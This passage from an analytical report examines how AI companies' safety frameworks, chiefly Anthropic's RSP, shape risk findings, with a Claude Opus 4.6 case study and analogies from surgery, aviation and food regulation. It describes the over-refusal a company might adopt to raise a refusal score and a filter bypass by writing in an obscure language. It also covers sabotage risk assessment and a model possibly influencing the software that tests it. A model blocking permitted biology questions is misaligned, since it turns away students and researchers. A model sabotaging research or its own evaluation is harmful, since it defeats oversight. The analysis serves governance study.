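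The report described what Anthropic was doing and made staff expect to have to explain any departure from that description. Unlike the pause commitment, it did not threaten to halt a launch. Most of its benefit came from writing and publishing it, which a company could do even if its framework were easy to revise. Anthropic later treated the report as a prototype for its Risk Reports.

### How far to trust one company's account

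Nearly everything known about how the RSP affected people inside Anthropic comes from its own employees, above all Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and then led its redesign. His account of its effect on jailbreaks is more credible than his role might suggest, because he was arguing that the old RSP had serious faults and still credited it with something he thinks would not otherwise have happened.

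His explanation of why it worked calls for more caution. Karnofsky attributes most of the effect to everyone knowing that the company had declared a goal and that its leaders cared about it. He gives less weight to the threat of a delayed launch. This explanation supports the Roadmap he helped design, which keeps public goals but drops the threat. By contrast, Nick Joseph, who led model training at Anthropic, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the RSP "aligns commercial incentives with safety goals" and put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. Such pressure is easiest to explain if a product cannot be released until the safety work is done. Anthropic had both a declared goal and a condition on its launches while it prepared for ASL-3, so its experience cannot show whether the goal alone would have been enough.

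There is also no comparison case to show what Anthropic would have done without an RSP. Anthropic says that some other companies have since introduced similar filters for biological weapons. They might have done so out of fear of misuse or lawsuits, and Anthropic might have built its filters for the same reasons without an RSP. Or they might have copied Anthropic, in which case the RSP influenced more than one company. It would help to know how much the same models' resistance to jailbreaks improved over the same period on dangerous topics outside the RSP. A much smaller gain there would suggest the policy mattered, though some topics are harder to defend than others.

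The account makes it likely that the RSP sped up the work on jailbreaks, but a less binding policy might have done as well.

### The case for tighter wording

Unlike Karnofsky, several researchers conclude that frameworks should leave companies less discretion. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) collects their criticisms that frameworks are too vague, cover too few risks, and give outsiders too little to verify. Critics have proposed numerical limits on risk, and the British government has recommended thresholds that observers with the same information would apply in the same way.

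Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants companies to make more demanding commitments and keep updating them. Pistillo would replace loosely defined thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Standards bodies would agree on the list so that companies could not each choose their own measure. Companies would also commit to writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, at set stages of development and release. Their safeguards would depend on how much confidence the safety case provided, and they would use what they learned from writing it to revise the framework.

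Anthropic's security work supports the critics on one point. If the RSP had specified from the start which insiders it covered, staff would have known what they were building and the company would have had less to settle in a footnote. But a precise commitment is not necessarily a good one. In the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security. It reported 5.2%, including "security-adjacent roles". That figure is easy to check against the range, but it shows little about whether a thief could get the weights. The requirement for robustness against misuse was far vaguer, and it seems to have produced the more impressive result.

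GovAI suggests commitments that would be precise and not very burdensome. Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. It could keep both promises whatever its rivals did, so it could not cite competition as a reason to drop them as easily as it did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Neither promise would stop a determined board from approving a dangerous model, but the directors would have to take responsibility for the decision.

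## How a public threshold can distort what a company finds

When a launch depends on a safety rule, the company has a reason to conclude that the rule doesn't apply. Karnofsky says this became a problem at Anthropic once ASL-3 was in place and staff turned to the thresholds above it. These included CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically speed up AI research and development.

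Anthropic had never specified the safeguards for either threshold in detail, but people generally assumed they included protection against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought would require a pause or something close to it. Staff assessing a new model therefore knew that declaring it had crossed a threshold could be "extremely damaging to the company", and he saw little public benefit in doing so. He describes enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

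Distant goals were also a problem. Work towards ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but ASL-4 was so daunting that staff had two poor options. They could gamble on long shots that would probably waste their effort, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the full requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that a public goal drives work best when it is ambitious but achievable.

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that security against states was unachievable and that the company would change the ASL-4 standard before it had to meet it. He says nearly all of them dismissed the warning. If he is right, Anthropic could have set a more realistic goal much earlier and still made it a firm promise.

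Karnofsky also complains that a pass-or-fail rule makes staff focus on its wording. They have to argue that a model is below the threshold or that its safeguards meet the requirement, when it might be more useful to ask how dangerous the model is and how to make it less dangerous.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky calls it a "grey zone" when a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high either. Anthropic has been in this position with biological weapons since it activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In its announcement of RSP 3.0, Anthropic said that one reason such trials leave so much unresolved is that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

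The early case for frameworks largely assumed that a company would lose its evidence of safety and gain evidence of danger at about the same time, so it could stop and show governments why. If years separate the two, a company that stops after losing its evidence of safety would do so alone, with little evidence of danger to show anyone. Karnofsky expects that most people would see this as crying wolf and that some rivals would treat it as an opportunity.

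A commenter on his post drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The commenter argued that if nobody can measure the risk well, no company knows which of its models will turn out to be destructive. The commenter found it perverse that Anthropic gave up red lines after discovering how hard it was to tell whether a model had crossed one.

Both sides accept that the measurements are poor, but they disagree about who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. Under the burden of proof that Anthropic adopted in 2024, the company did. That rule is cautious, but if tests are inconclusive across a wide range of capabilities, a company could spend years meeting a very expensive requirement because of models that were in fact harmless.

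### What a declaration costs

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the cost of a duty can change what a company declares. Suppose staff think there is a probability *p* that a model has crossed a threshold. If the company declares a crossing, it pays a cost C for the safeguards and delay, whether or not the crossing is real. If it stays silent and the crossing is real, it loses H, through an accident, a lawsuit or a scandal. Staying silent therefore has an expected cost of *p* × H, and a company that considers only its own interests declares a crossing when

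*p* > C/H.

If H is 10 and C is 1, the company declares a crossing once the probability exceeds 10%. If C rises to 8, it waits until the probability exceeds 80%. If staff put the probability at 40%, the company would declare a crossing in the first case but not in the second, although the model and the evidence are the same.

Suppose the framework requires the company to act whenever the probability is above 10%. If C is 8, the rule conflicts with the company's interests for every model whose probability is between 10% and 80%, and most models in the grey zone will be in that range.

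A public threshold can distort a company's findings even if nobody lies. Staff can ask for one more test, look for a flaw in a surprisingly high score, or point out that the threshold says "fully" or "substantially". Each of these can be good science, but the findings become biased if staff do them only when a result is alarming.

The company's H also leaves out most of the harm to everyone else. If a real crossing would cause 100 units of harm worldwide and the company would bear only 10 of them, then with C at 8, the company would wait until a crossing was 80% likely before declaring one, even though a declaration would be worthwhile for the world at 8%.

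A company or a government can bring the two closer. A penalty for concealment that raised H to 80 would bring the bar back down to 10%, even with C at 8. Cheaper safeguards would also lower the bar, and Anthropic's early work on the ASL-3 protections had a similar effect.

### Removing the safeguard to lower the cost

The quickest way to lower C is to drop the safeguard, but this also lowers H. Suppose the company's loss of 10 is made up of 8 from an accident that the safeguard would have prevented and 2 from the scandal if people learn that the company kept quiet. Without the safeguard, a declaration costs only 1, perhaps in bad publicity. But declaring no longer prevents the accident, so staying silent about a real crossing costs the company only an extra 2. The bar is therefore 1/2, or 50%, which is lower than 80% but much higher than the 10% it would be if only C had changed.

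If a model has a 60% chance of having crossed the threshold, the expected loss from an accident is 0.6 × 8, or 4.8, under either rule. Under the expensive rule the company says nothing, while under the cheap rule it tells the public that the model has probably crossed. This disclosure makes the model safer only if someone acts on it.

GovAI made much the same objection when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in RSP 3.0. It thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In its view, a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. GovAI did not expect people to react the same way to a report that called the risk unacceptable but defended the deployment anyway.

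GovAI still preferred the change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. It also considered whether the company could have kept the commitment and relied on its escape clause. The clause would have spared the company a pause, but it would have shifted the pressure to another judgment. Staff would have had a reason to argue that Anthropic's model added little to the risk from its competitors, even when it added a lot.

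### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI R&D-4 threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, the point at which a model could "fully automate" the job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. A crossing would have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals. It would not have required a pause. The decision was still difficult, even though a crossing would have had only minor consequences for the company.

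Anthropic designed automated tests so that a low enough score would rule out a model having crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company had already needed careful judgment to clear Claude Opus 4.5, and that Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. One test asks a model to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set. On a collection of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out a crossing, but Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Opus 4.6 still failed some tests, including the harder part of one that involved writing a compiler.

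Anthropic therefore relied mainly on surveying sixteen of its technical staff. The company asked them whether, with three months of work on tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. By its account, each had either judged an easier or different threshold or thought less of the model on reflection, and it reported a final count of zero out of sixteen.

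There were reasons to doubt the five original answers. Some of the same respondents had also said the model could not handle a week-long task even with help, or that it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic's records of staff use also showed the model failing many times on tasks a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

But the survey left the company a lot of discretion. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as a crossing. It had also deliberately included staff other than the heaviest users, on whom earlier surveys had concentrated. Anthropic explained that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

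Anthropic's first Risk Report also relied on the same survey. METR points out in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey's title and opening line stated its purpose, which may have encouraged answers that would rule out ASL-4. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, so all sixteen people could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%.

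METR also thought that following up only the alarming answers could bias the result. It saw summaries of those conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had its own test results, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the Risk Report's evidence.

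METR's criticism of the threshold itself supports Karnofsky's worry about the wording of rules. AI might carry out all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction of research. Research would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still become dangerously fast. Staff who concentrate on ruling out full automation could miss this acceleration.

Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out a crossing of the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that the margin was unclear. It thought it highly likely that near-future models could cross the threshold. On its policy page, Anthropic admitted that the judgment had become more subjective than it would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for the next generation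 of models.

Anthropic responded by writing the risk assessment that crossing the threshold would have required, without declaring that the model had crossed it. The *Sabotage Risk Report* assesses whether the model might misuse its access inside an AI company or a government, for example by distorting safety research or planting weaknesses in code. Anthropic's main argument is that its training was unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that tests found no such goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. Anthropic also considered its monitoring and security, and judged the risk "very low but not negligible".

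METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. METR had access to the unredacted report. By March 3, Anthropic had sent a revised version, which METR (2026) also reviewed.

This was a sensible way to deal with the doubt. Because Anthropic had decided to write the report either way, it didn't have to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold before acting. This gave it less reason to bias the finding and kept the safeguard in place. A company can do the same with any safeguard that is practical to apply early, but it can hardly pause as a precaution every time a test is inconclusive.

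Anthropic abandoned the threshold two weeks later. According to GovAI, RSP 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold at roughly the higher level, and the company no longer promised the written case that AI R&D-4 had required. The new Risk Reports may include some of the same information, and they don't depend on a model crossing a threshold. Even so, Anthropic had just said that its next models would probably cross the threshold it removed.

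### Publication or the attached consequence

Karnofsky's complaints concern a rule that was public, had a burdensome consequence and was hard to change. Any of these features could have caused the problems he describes. Three decisions under the old RSP help distinguish their effects.

| Threshold and model | What a crossing required | What Anthropic did when in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical and biological weapons (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | ASL-3 protections, which staff had prepared in advance | Applied them without settling whether the model had crossed |
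| AI R&D-4 (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | ASL-3 security, already in place, and a written case about risk | Found no crossing, but wrote a risk report anyway |
| CBRN-4 (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Stronger safeguards, which Karnofsky thought would mean a pause or severe restrictions | Found no crossing and kept the ASL-3 protections |

All three thresholds were public, and Anthropic acted on its doubts about two of them. The exception was CBRN-4, which had the most expensive consequence. Anthropic admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about that threshold too, and promised more work on tests, threat models and safeguards. One would expect this pattern if C/H matters more than publication.

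Three decisions are a small sample, however, and the model may have been further from CBRN-4. In one trial, PhD-level biologists used Opus 4.6 to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus. Their plans averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. For this round it lowered that figure to 1.8, because experts thought that even a few critical failures would stop someone in a real laboratory.

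The result was the same under either figure, so the change did not clear this model. But the previous model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6, not far above the old warning level. The new level gave Anthropic much more room before a test result would trigger a warning. The experts may well have been right, but the company could move the warning level without revising the RSP, whose text had not changed since May 2025. When a rule is hard to change, staff under pressure can adjust the tests that determine whether it applies.

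OpenAI's experience with Astra is evidence against a simple version of the argument. OpenAI declared the threshold crossed even though its framework called for halting development at that level. But the company had paused only some of the work, so the declaration caused a much shorter delay than the years-long pause Karnofsky feared.

There is also direct evidence that publication can help a company learn. Karnofsky and Anthropic both say that writing the public ASL-3 safeguards report improved the company's understanding. The Opus 4.6 system card disclosed the five dissenting answers, which allowed outsiders to question the final count of zero. METR questioned it because one of the five respondents had never answered the question directly.

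Publication probably adds to the pressure when it comes with a promise that would be expensive to keep. A company can break a private rule quietly, but a public promise to pause makes it harder to continue after declaring that a threshold has been crossed, which gives staff another reason not to declare it. But publishing an assessment is different from publishing a promise about what will follow from it. Karnofsky wanted more public assessment, and objected to writing it under a policy that attached dire consequences to particular conclusions.

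### The year it took to change the rule

Karnofsky pushed for the redesign from February 2025 to February 2026. During that time, Anthropic assessed and released Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under a policy that, in his view, distorted its risk assessment "on a daily basis". If he is right, a year is a long time to leave the fault in place, especially in a field where a laboratory study can be out of date before it ends.

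He blames the way people had come to treat the RSP as a "sacred cow" and to see any loosening of it as dishonourable, whatever the reasons. He adds that he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how hard it would be to revise. This may be the more important drawback of freezing commitments, because a company that expects to be condemned for correcting a promise has good reason to promise very little.

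The delay is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. The change that took a year removed Anthropic's best-known promise, and some of that time presumably went into designing the replacement. Karnofsky describes asking, for every goal in the Roadmap, who would have to be involved and whether they thought it was feasible. Anthropic also amended the RSP in March and May 2025, while he was pushing for the redesign. After RSP 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, was the fourth revision in under five months.

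Some of that friction may also have been useful. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began his campaign. If the company had agreed with him at once, it might have dropped the condition on launches before staff finished the filters that he considers the RSP's main success. Staff might have finished the filters anyway.

The difficulty of revising a rule probably matters most when the rule's consequence is burdensome. If staff think a rule is unreasonable and can't change it, they can avoid the consequence only by finding that the rule doesn't apply. Making the rule easier to change removes some of the pressure to reach that finding, but it also lets the company drop a sound rule just before it becomes burdensome. Making the safeguard less burdensome, where possible, avoids both problems.

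### The critics' reply

The critic who objected to abandoning red lines also thought Karnofsky had misdiagnosed the problem. The critic argued that if staff felt pressure to misrepresent the risk, that called Anthropic's "ability to self-govern into question", and that the company had responded by removing the consequence, which left it free to deploy unsafe models. The critic expected the pressure to return in other forms, because safety and commercial success would conflict more often as AI became more powerful.

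Karnofsky replied that he had been describing psychological pressure, the kind that makes people reluctant to admit mistakes, not pressure from executives. He did not see it as a failure of governance. This answers the suggestion that someone at Anthropic had pressured the assessors, but the problem remains. It is much harder to stop employees from hoping for a particular result than to forbid managers to interfere with a finding, especially if the employees know how the other result would affect their employer.

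The natural remedy is to have someone who doesn't bear the consequence of the finding make or check it. Karnofsky partly accepts this. He favours outside review and says that reviewers would lack the "problematic incentives" that Anthropic has. But RSP 3.0 requires such review only in narrow circumstances, and GovAI concluded that for now the company would be "grading its own homework". If independent assessors had judged CBRN-4 from the start, Anthropic might have been able to keep the consequence and still get an honest finding, though it would then have had to decide whether it was willing to pause.

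Some pressure would remain even without a threshold. Anthropic says its staff were short of time and used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested it. The company worried that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment this way, and that hurried teams might accept code they did not fully understand. The pace of development caused that haste, which would affect a Risk Report with no consequences attached as much as a decision about a threshold.

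Most of the evidence for the distortion argument comes from Karnofsky, whose diagnosis again supports the redesign he led. One commenter also noted that he stands to gain from Anthropic's success through his marriage. On the other hand, he was defending the company when he made the awkward admission that a safety policy had put pressure on its safety findings. GovAI repeats the argument about incentives but offers no separate evidence that those incentives changed a finding.

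Anthropic could test his account against its own records. If the prospect of a pause affected the assessments, early drafts should contain stronger warnings than final ones, and the difference should be largest for the thresholds with the most burdensome consequences. The difference should also have shrunk after February 2026.

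## What other industries show about publication and learning

Most of the evidence on how safety frameworks affect people inside AI companies comes from Anthropic and covers barely three years. Hospitals, airlines and food processors have published safety information, or deliberately kept it confidential, for decades. In a few cases, researchers could compare places that adopted a practice with places that did not.

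### Published scores for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates that November. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking harder cases.

Early studies reported dramatic improvements in care. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) suspected that those studies had looked at the wrong people, because they followed only patients who had the operation. Surgeons decide whom to operate on, and they can see things the records leave out, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. A surgeon who turned away patients who were sicker than their records showed would get a better score without operating any better.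 In an earlier survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the scores had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

The researchers therefore followed elderly people who arrived at a hospital with a heart attack, a group that surgeons could not select. They used the records of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to track about 1.77 million of these patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They judged how ill patients had been beforehand by how much hospital care each had needed in the previous year.

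Heart attack patients in the two states became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have bypass surgery, on a base of 13.1%, and all the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open an artery. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and their rate of second heart attacks by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5%. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among sicker patients, but another did not.

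When Dranove and colleagues used the earlier method, which counted only people who had the operation, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. So the published figure improved while sicker heart patients were doing worse.

The scores did some good. More of the sickest patients ended up at teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. The study also covers at most the first four years of each programme, and it suggests that the long-run benefits could be large, as weak surgeons left the field and others improved. Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke that found both patient selection and better quality when states published the scores. There is therefore stronger evidence that the scores led to patient selection than that they did harm overall.

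An AI company that publishes a safety score can select more of what goes into it than a surgeon could, because the company usually chooses the test, the model version and how hard the testers try. If the score is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model refuses, the company can raise it by making the model refuse nearly all biology questions. Students and vaccine researchers would then be turned away, like the sicker patients. But few customers choose a chatbot by its score on a weapons test, so the company may be less tempted than a surgeon to raise its score this way, unless a launch depends on the result.

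Dranove and colleagues suggested scoring hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, rather than only those who get a particular operation. California and Wisconsin already did something similar, and the researchers found no robust evidence of the same selection there. An AI company could likewise report results on tests someone else chose for every model above a certain size, including models only its staff use.

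### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). A United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided the same accident that October, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the warning stayed within the company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and the pilots' union told the agency that a different body had to receive the reports. The union proposed NASA, which has no such powers, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

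A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may call the pilot for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name and destroys the original. Reports that the analysts select for fuller study go into a public database with identifying details removed.

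By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports, sent out 7,436 safety alerts (about one for every 280 reports) and published 64 studies. Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move an X that keeps pilots off a stretch of pavement. NASA cannot order fixes, and these totals don't measure how many accidents the system prevented. But the contrast with the FAA's empty programme is strong evidence that people report more when the recipient can't punish them.

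The FAA did not relax its safety rules to get this information. It can find that a pilot broke a rule even when it waives the penalty. Aviation therefore has both fixed rules and a confidential way to learn from breaches, with a separate organisation responsible for each.

AI companies could copy aviation's use of a separate body to collect reports more easily than its anonymity. Anthropic runs its own channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches, although it might be the company at fault. An outside body could collect reports from several companies and publish the lessons. But removing names might not hide who wrote a report, because only a handful of people may know how a particular filter failed, whereas thousands of pilots fly similar routes. Immunity would also have to come from a different source, since pilots fear the regulator, while AI researchers have no licence to lose and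 are more likely to fear their employer.

### Better-led wards recorded more errors

The number of reports sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does not measure how dangerous flying is. Reports rose 22-fold, from about 400 a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, without a matching rise in danger. They fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic kept most aircraft on the ground. The article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake the reports for a valid statistical sample.

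Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, ran into the same problem in hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which summarizes her 1996 paper, reports that across eight units, the rate of detected drug errors was higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors. Edmondson explained that the detected rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them.

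Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes open units where nurse managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. A nurse in a more punitive unit said of one error, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Eight units are a small sample, however, and counts of detected errors alone can't rule out that the better-led units really did make more errors.

If one company has 100 incidents and its staff report 20% of them, it records 20. If another has 50 and its staff report 80%, it records 40. The second company has half as many incidents but appears to have twice as many. If customers or regulators punish it for the higher number, its easiest remedy is to discourage reporting.

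This applies to the incidents that AI companies disclose, probably more strongly, because the companies also decide what counts as an incident. A count is more useful if the company also publishes how it finds incidents, since a rise after it installs better monitoring may not mean that more incidents occurred. Descriptions of individual cases are safer still to publish, because readers can learn from a case without knowing what share of the total it represents.

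### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had met a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

British military aircraft had needed a safety case since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the Nimrod's, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

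The review's executive summary, reprinted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" in the work the ministry paid for. The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports, and the project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

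Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Earlier warnings included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people came to accept as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described this pattern in her work on the Challenger disaster.

The Nimrod safety case became paperwork, but publicity was not the cause. It was written for the ministry and its contractors, and few people at the aircraft's own base knew it existed. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists the faults of military safety cases in general. Outside consultants wrote them at great length, often without having seen the aircraft, and tried to show that it was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process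 but not the substance, and the finished documents went unused.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly, but renaming them "risk cases" because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The armed services and their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short case for its whole life, backed by a single list of risks. The review also called for an independent airworthiness authority. The government agreed to that in principle, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*.

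One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail. Wilkinson, reviewing a paper by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, complained that it gave much more space to the Nimrod disaster than to writers with a different view. Wilkinson also said that data from the North Sea oil industry did not support her doubts about safety cases.

Parts of the Nimrod story apply well to AI. Anthropic's staff wrote the ASL-3 safeguards report themselves and, by Karnofsky's account, learned from doing so, which is roughly what Haddon-Cave hoped in-house writing would achieve. But the ministry wanted the aircraft to be safe for its own crews, while an AI company also wants to sell its model. The company's in-house safety case therefore needs a critic who has read it and has no stake in the conclusion. The purely procedural review that Anthropic promised in 2024 would not have provided such a critic.

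The comparison with AI is less close for the "safe anyway" assumption. METR partly relied on months of public use when it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating dangerous research. Those months are better evidence than the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, because a model able to do a researcher's job would probably show it in ordinary use, while a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe can stay hidden until it kills someone. Months of use without incident are much weaker evidence against rare failures, such as a model misbehaving only in unusual circumstances.

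### Rules that require a plan

A government can also require companies to do the kind of safety analysis that went wrong on the Nimrod. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts three kinds of rule. A regulator can require a specific technology, such as a particular smoke filter, or a result, such as emissions below a limit. The third kind, management-based regulation, requires a company to study its own hazards, plan how to control them, and usually keep checking whether the plan works.

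US rules require food processors to find the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and decide in advance what to do if a limit is not met. Each company chooses its own limits and methods, and government inspectors can read its plan and records.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach is most useful when the regulator can't easily measure the harm and when companies differ so much or change so quickly that no single technology suits them all. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and a safeguard that suits one year's models may not suit the next year's.

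The approach has a weakness, which the two authors illustrate with an example. Suppose that studying its own operations gives a company a 10% chance of finding a change that saves it $1 million. The study is then worth $100,000 on average, and the company will do it if it costs less. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will turn up a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million on it. The expected value becomes

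0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

so the company is better off not looking. An expensive duty can therefore discourage the search for a problem as well as its disclosure. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator who enforces plans must also require companies to make them, in a way that lets it see how they reached their conclusions.

Massachusetts avoided some of this problem by requiring less of companies. Since around 1990, those that use large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner has to certify the plan. The plan stays confidential, and the company doesn't have to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state credited the law with part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But many other New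 England states also cut toxic emissions faster than the national average without comparable laws.

The food rules went further, and compliance was poor. When the Department of Agriculture closely examined 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly all of which had an incomplete hazard analysis. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether staff were following the plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Even so, *Salmonella* became 10% to 60% less common in the meat the department sampled, depending on the product. These figures only compare levels before and after the rules, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) still described empirical studies of such rules as relatively few.

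Only about a dozen companies have frontier frameworks, compared with thousands of food plants, so an AI regulator with a small expert staff could read every plan before it took effect, as Canada does for fish processors. Food inspectors could count bacteria before and after the rule, but an AI regulator would have no comparable measure of whether the plans were preventing catastrophes. It would have to judge the quality of the planning itself, which the meat inspectors did not do well enough.

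### Four ways to publish one fault

These cases suggest that what a company publishes matters more than whether it publishes anything. Suppose an AI company's staff discover that users can get past its biology filter by writing in an obscure language. If the company publishes a count of incidents, the discovery makes the company look worse, and the next team to find a fault may hesitate to record it. If it publishes a refusal score, it can raise the score by blocking every biology question in that language.

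If an AI company has publicly promised not to offer a model with a known way past its filter, discovering one could force a quick repair. It could also start an argument about whether the discovery counts as a way past the filter. The medical, aviation and food cases are little help in judging how often that would happen, because none of them involves a promise that a company made voluntarily and could later withdraw. States imposed the surgeons' scores, and the food processors' duties are set by law.

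The company could instead publish its reasons: what went wrong, what it changed, and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Staff would then have less to lose from finding a fault, and outsiders would have an argument to criticize. A long document with little substance could also meet that requirement, as the Nimrod safety case did, so someone outside the team has to test the filter as well as read the explanation. That person would also need details left out of the public version, including the name of the language.

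## How the frameworks have been revised since 2023

Seven of the twelve companies with a framework have published at least one new version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists every public version up to July 2026, and the table uses the dates from that list.

| Developer | Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First RSP |
| | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Softer wording on pausing; longer interval between tests |
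| | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New thresholds for state weapons programmes and AI research |
| | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
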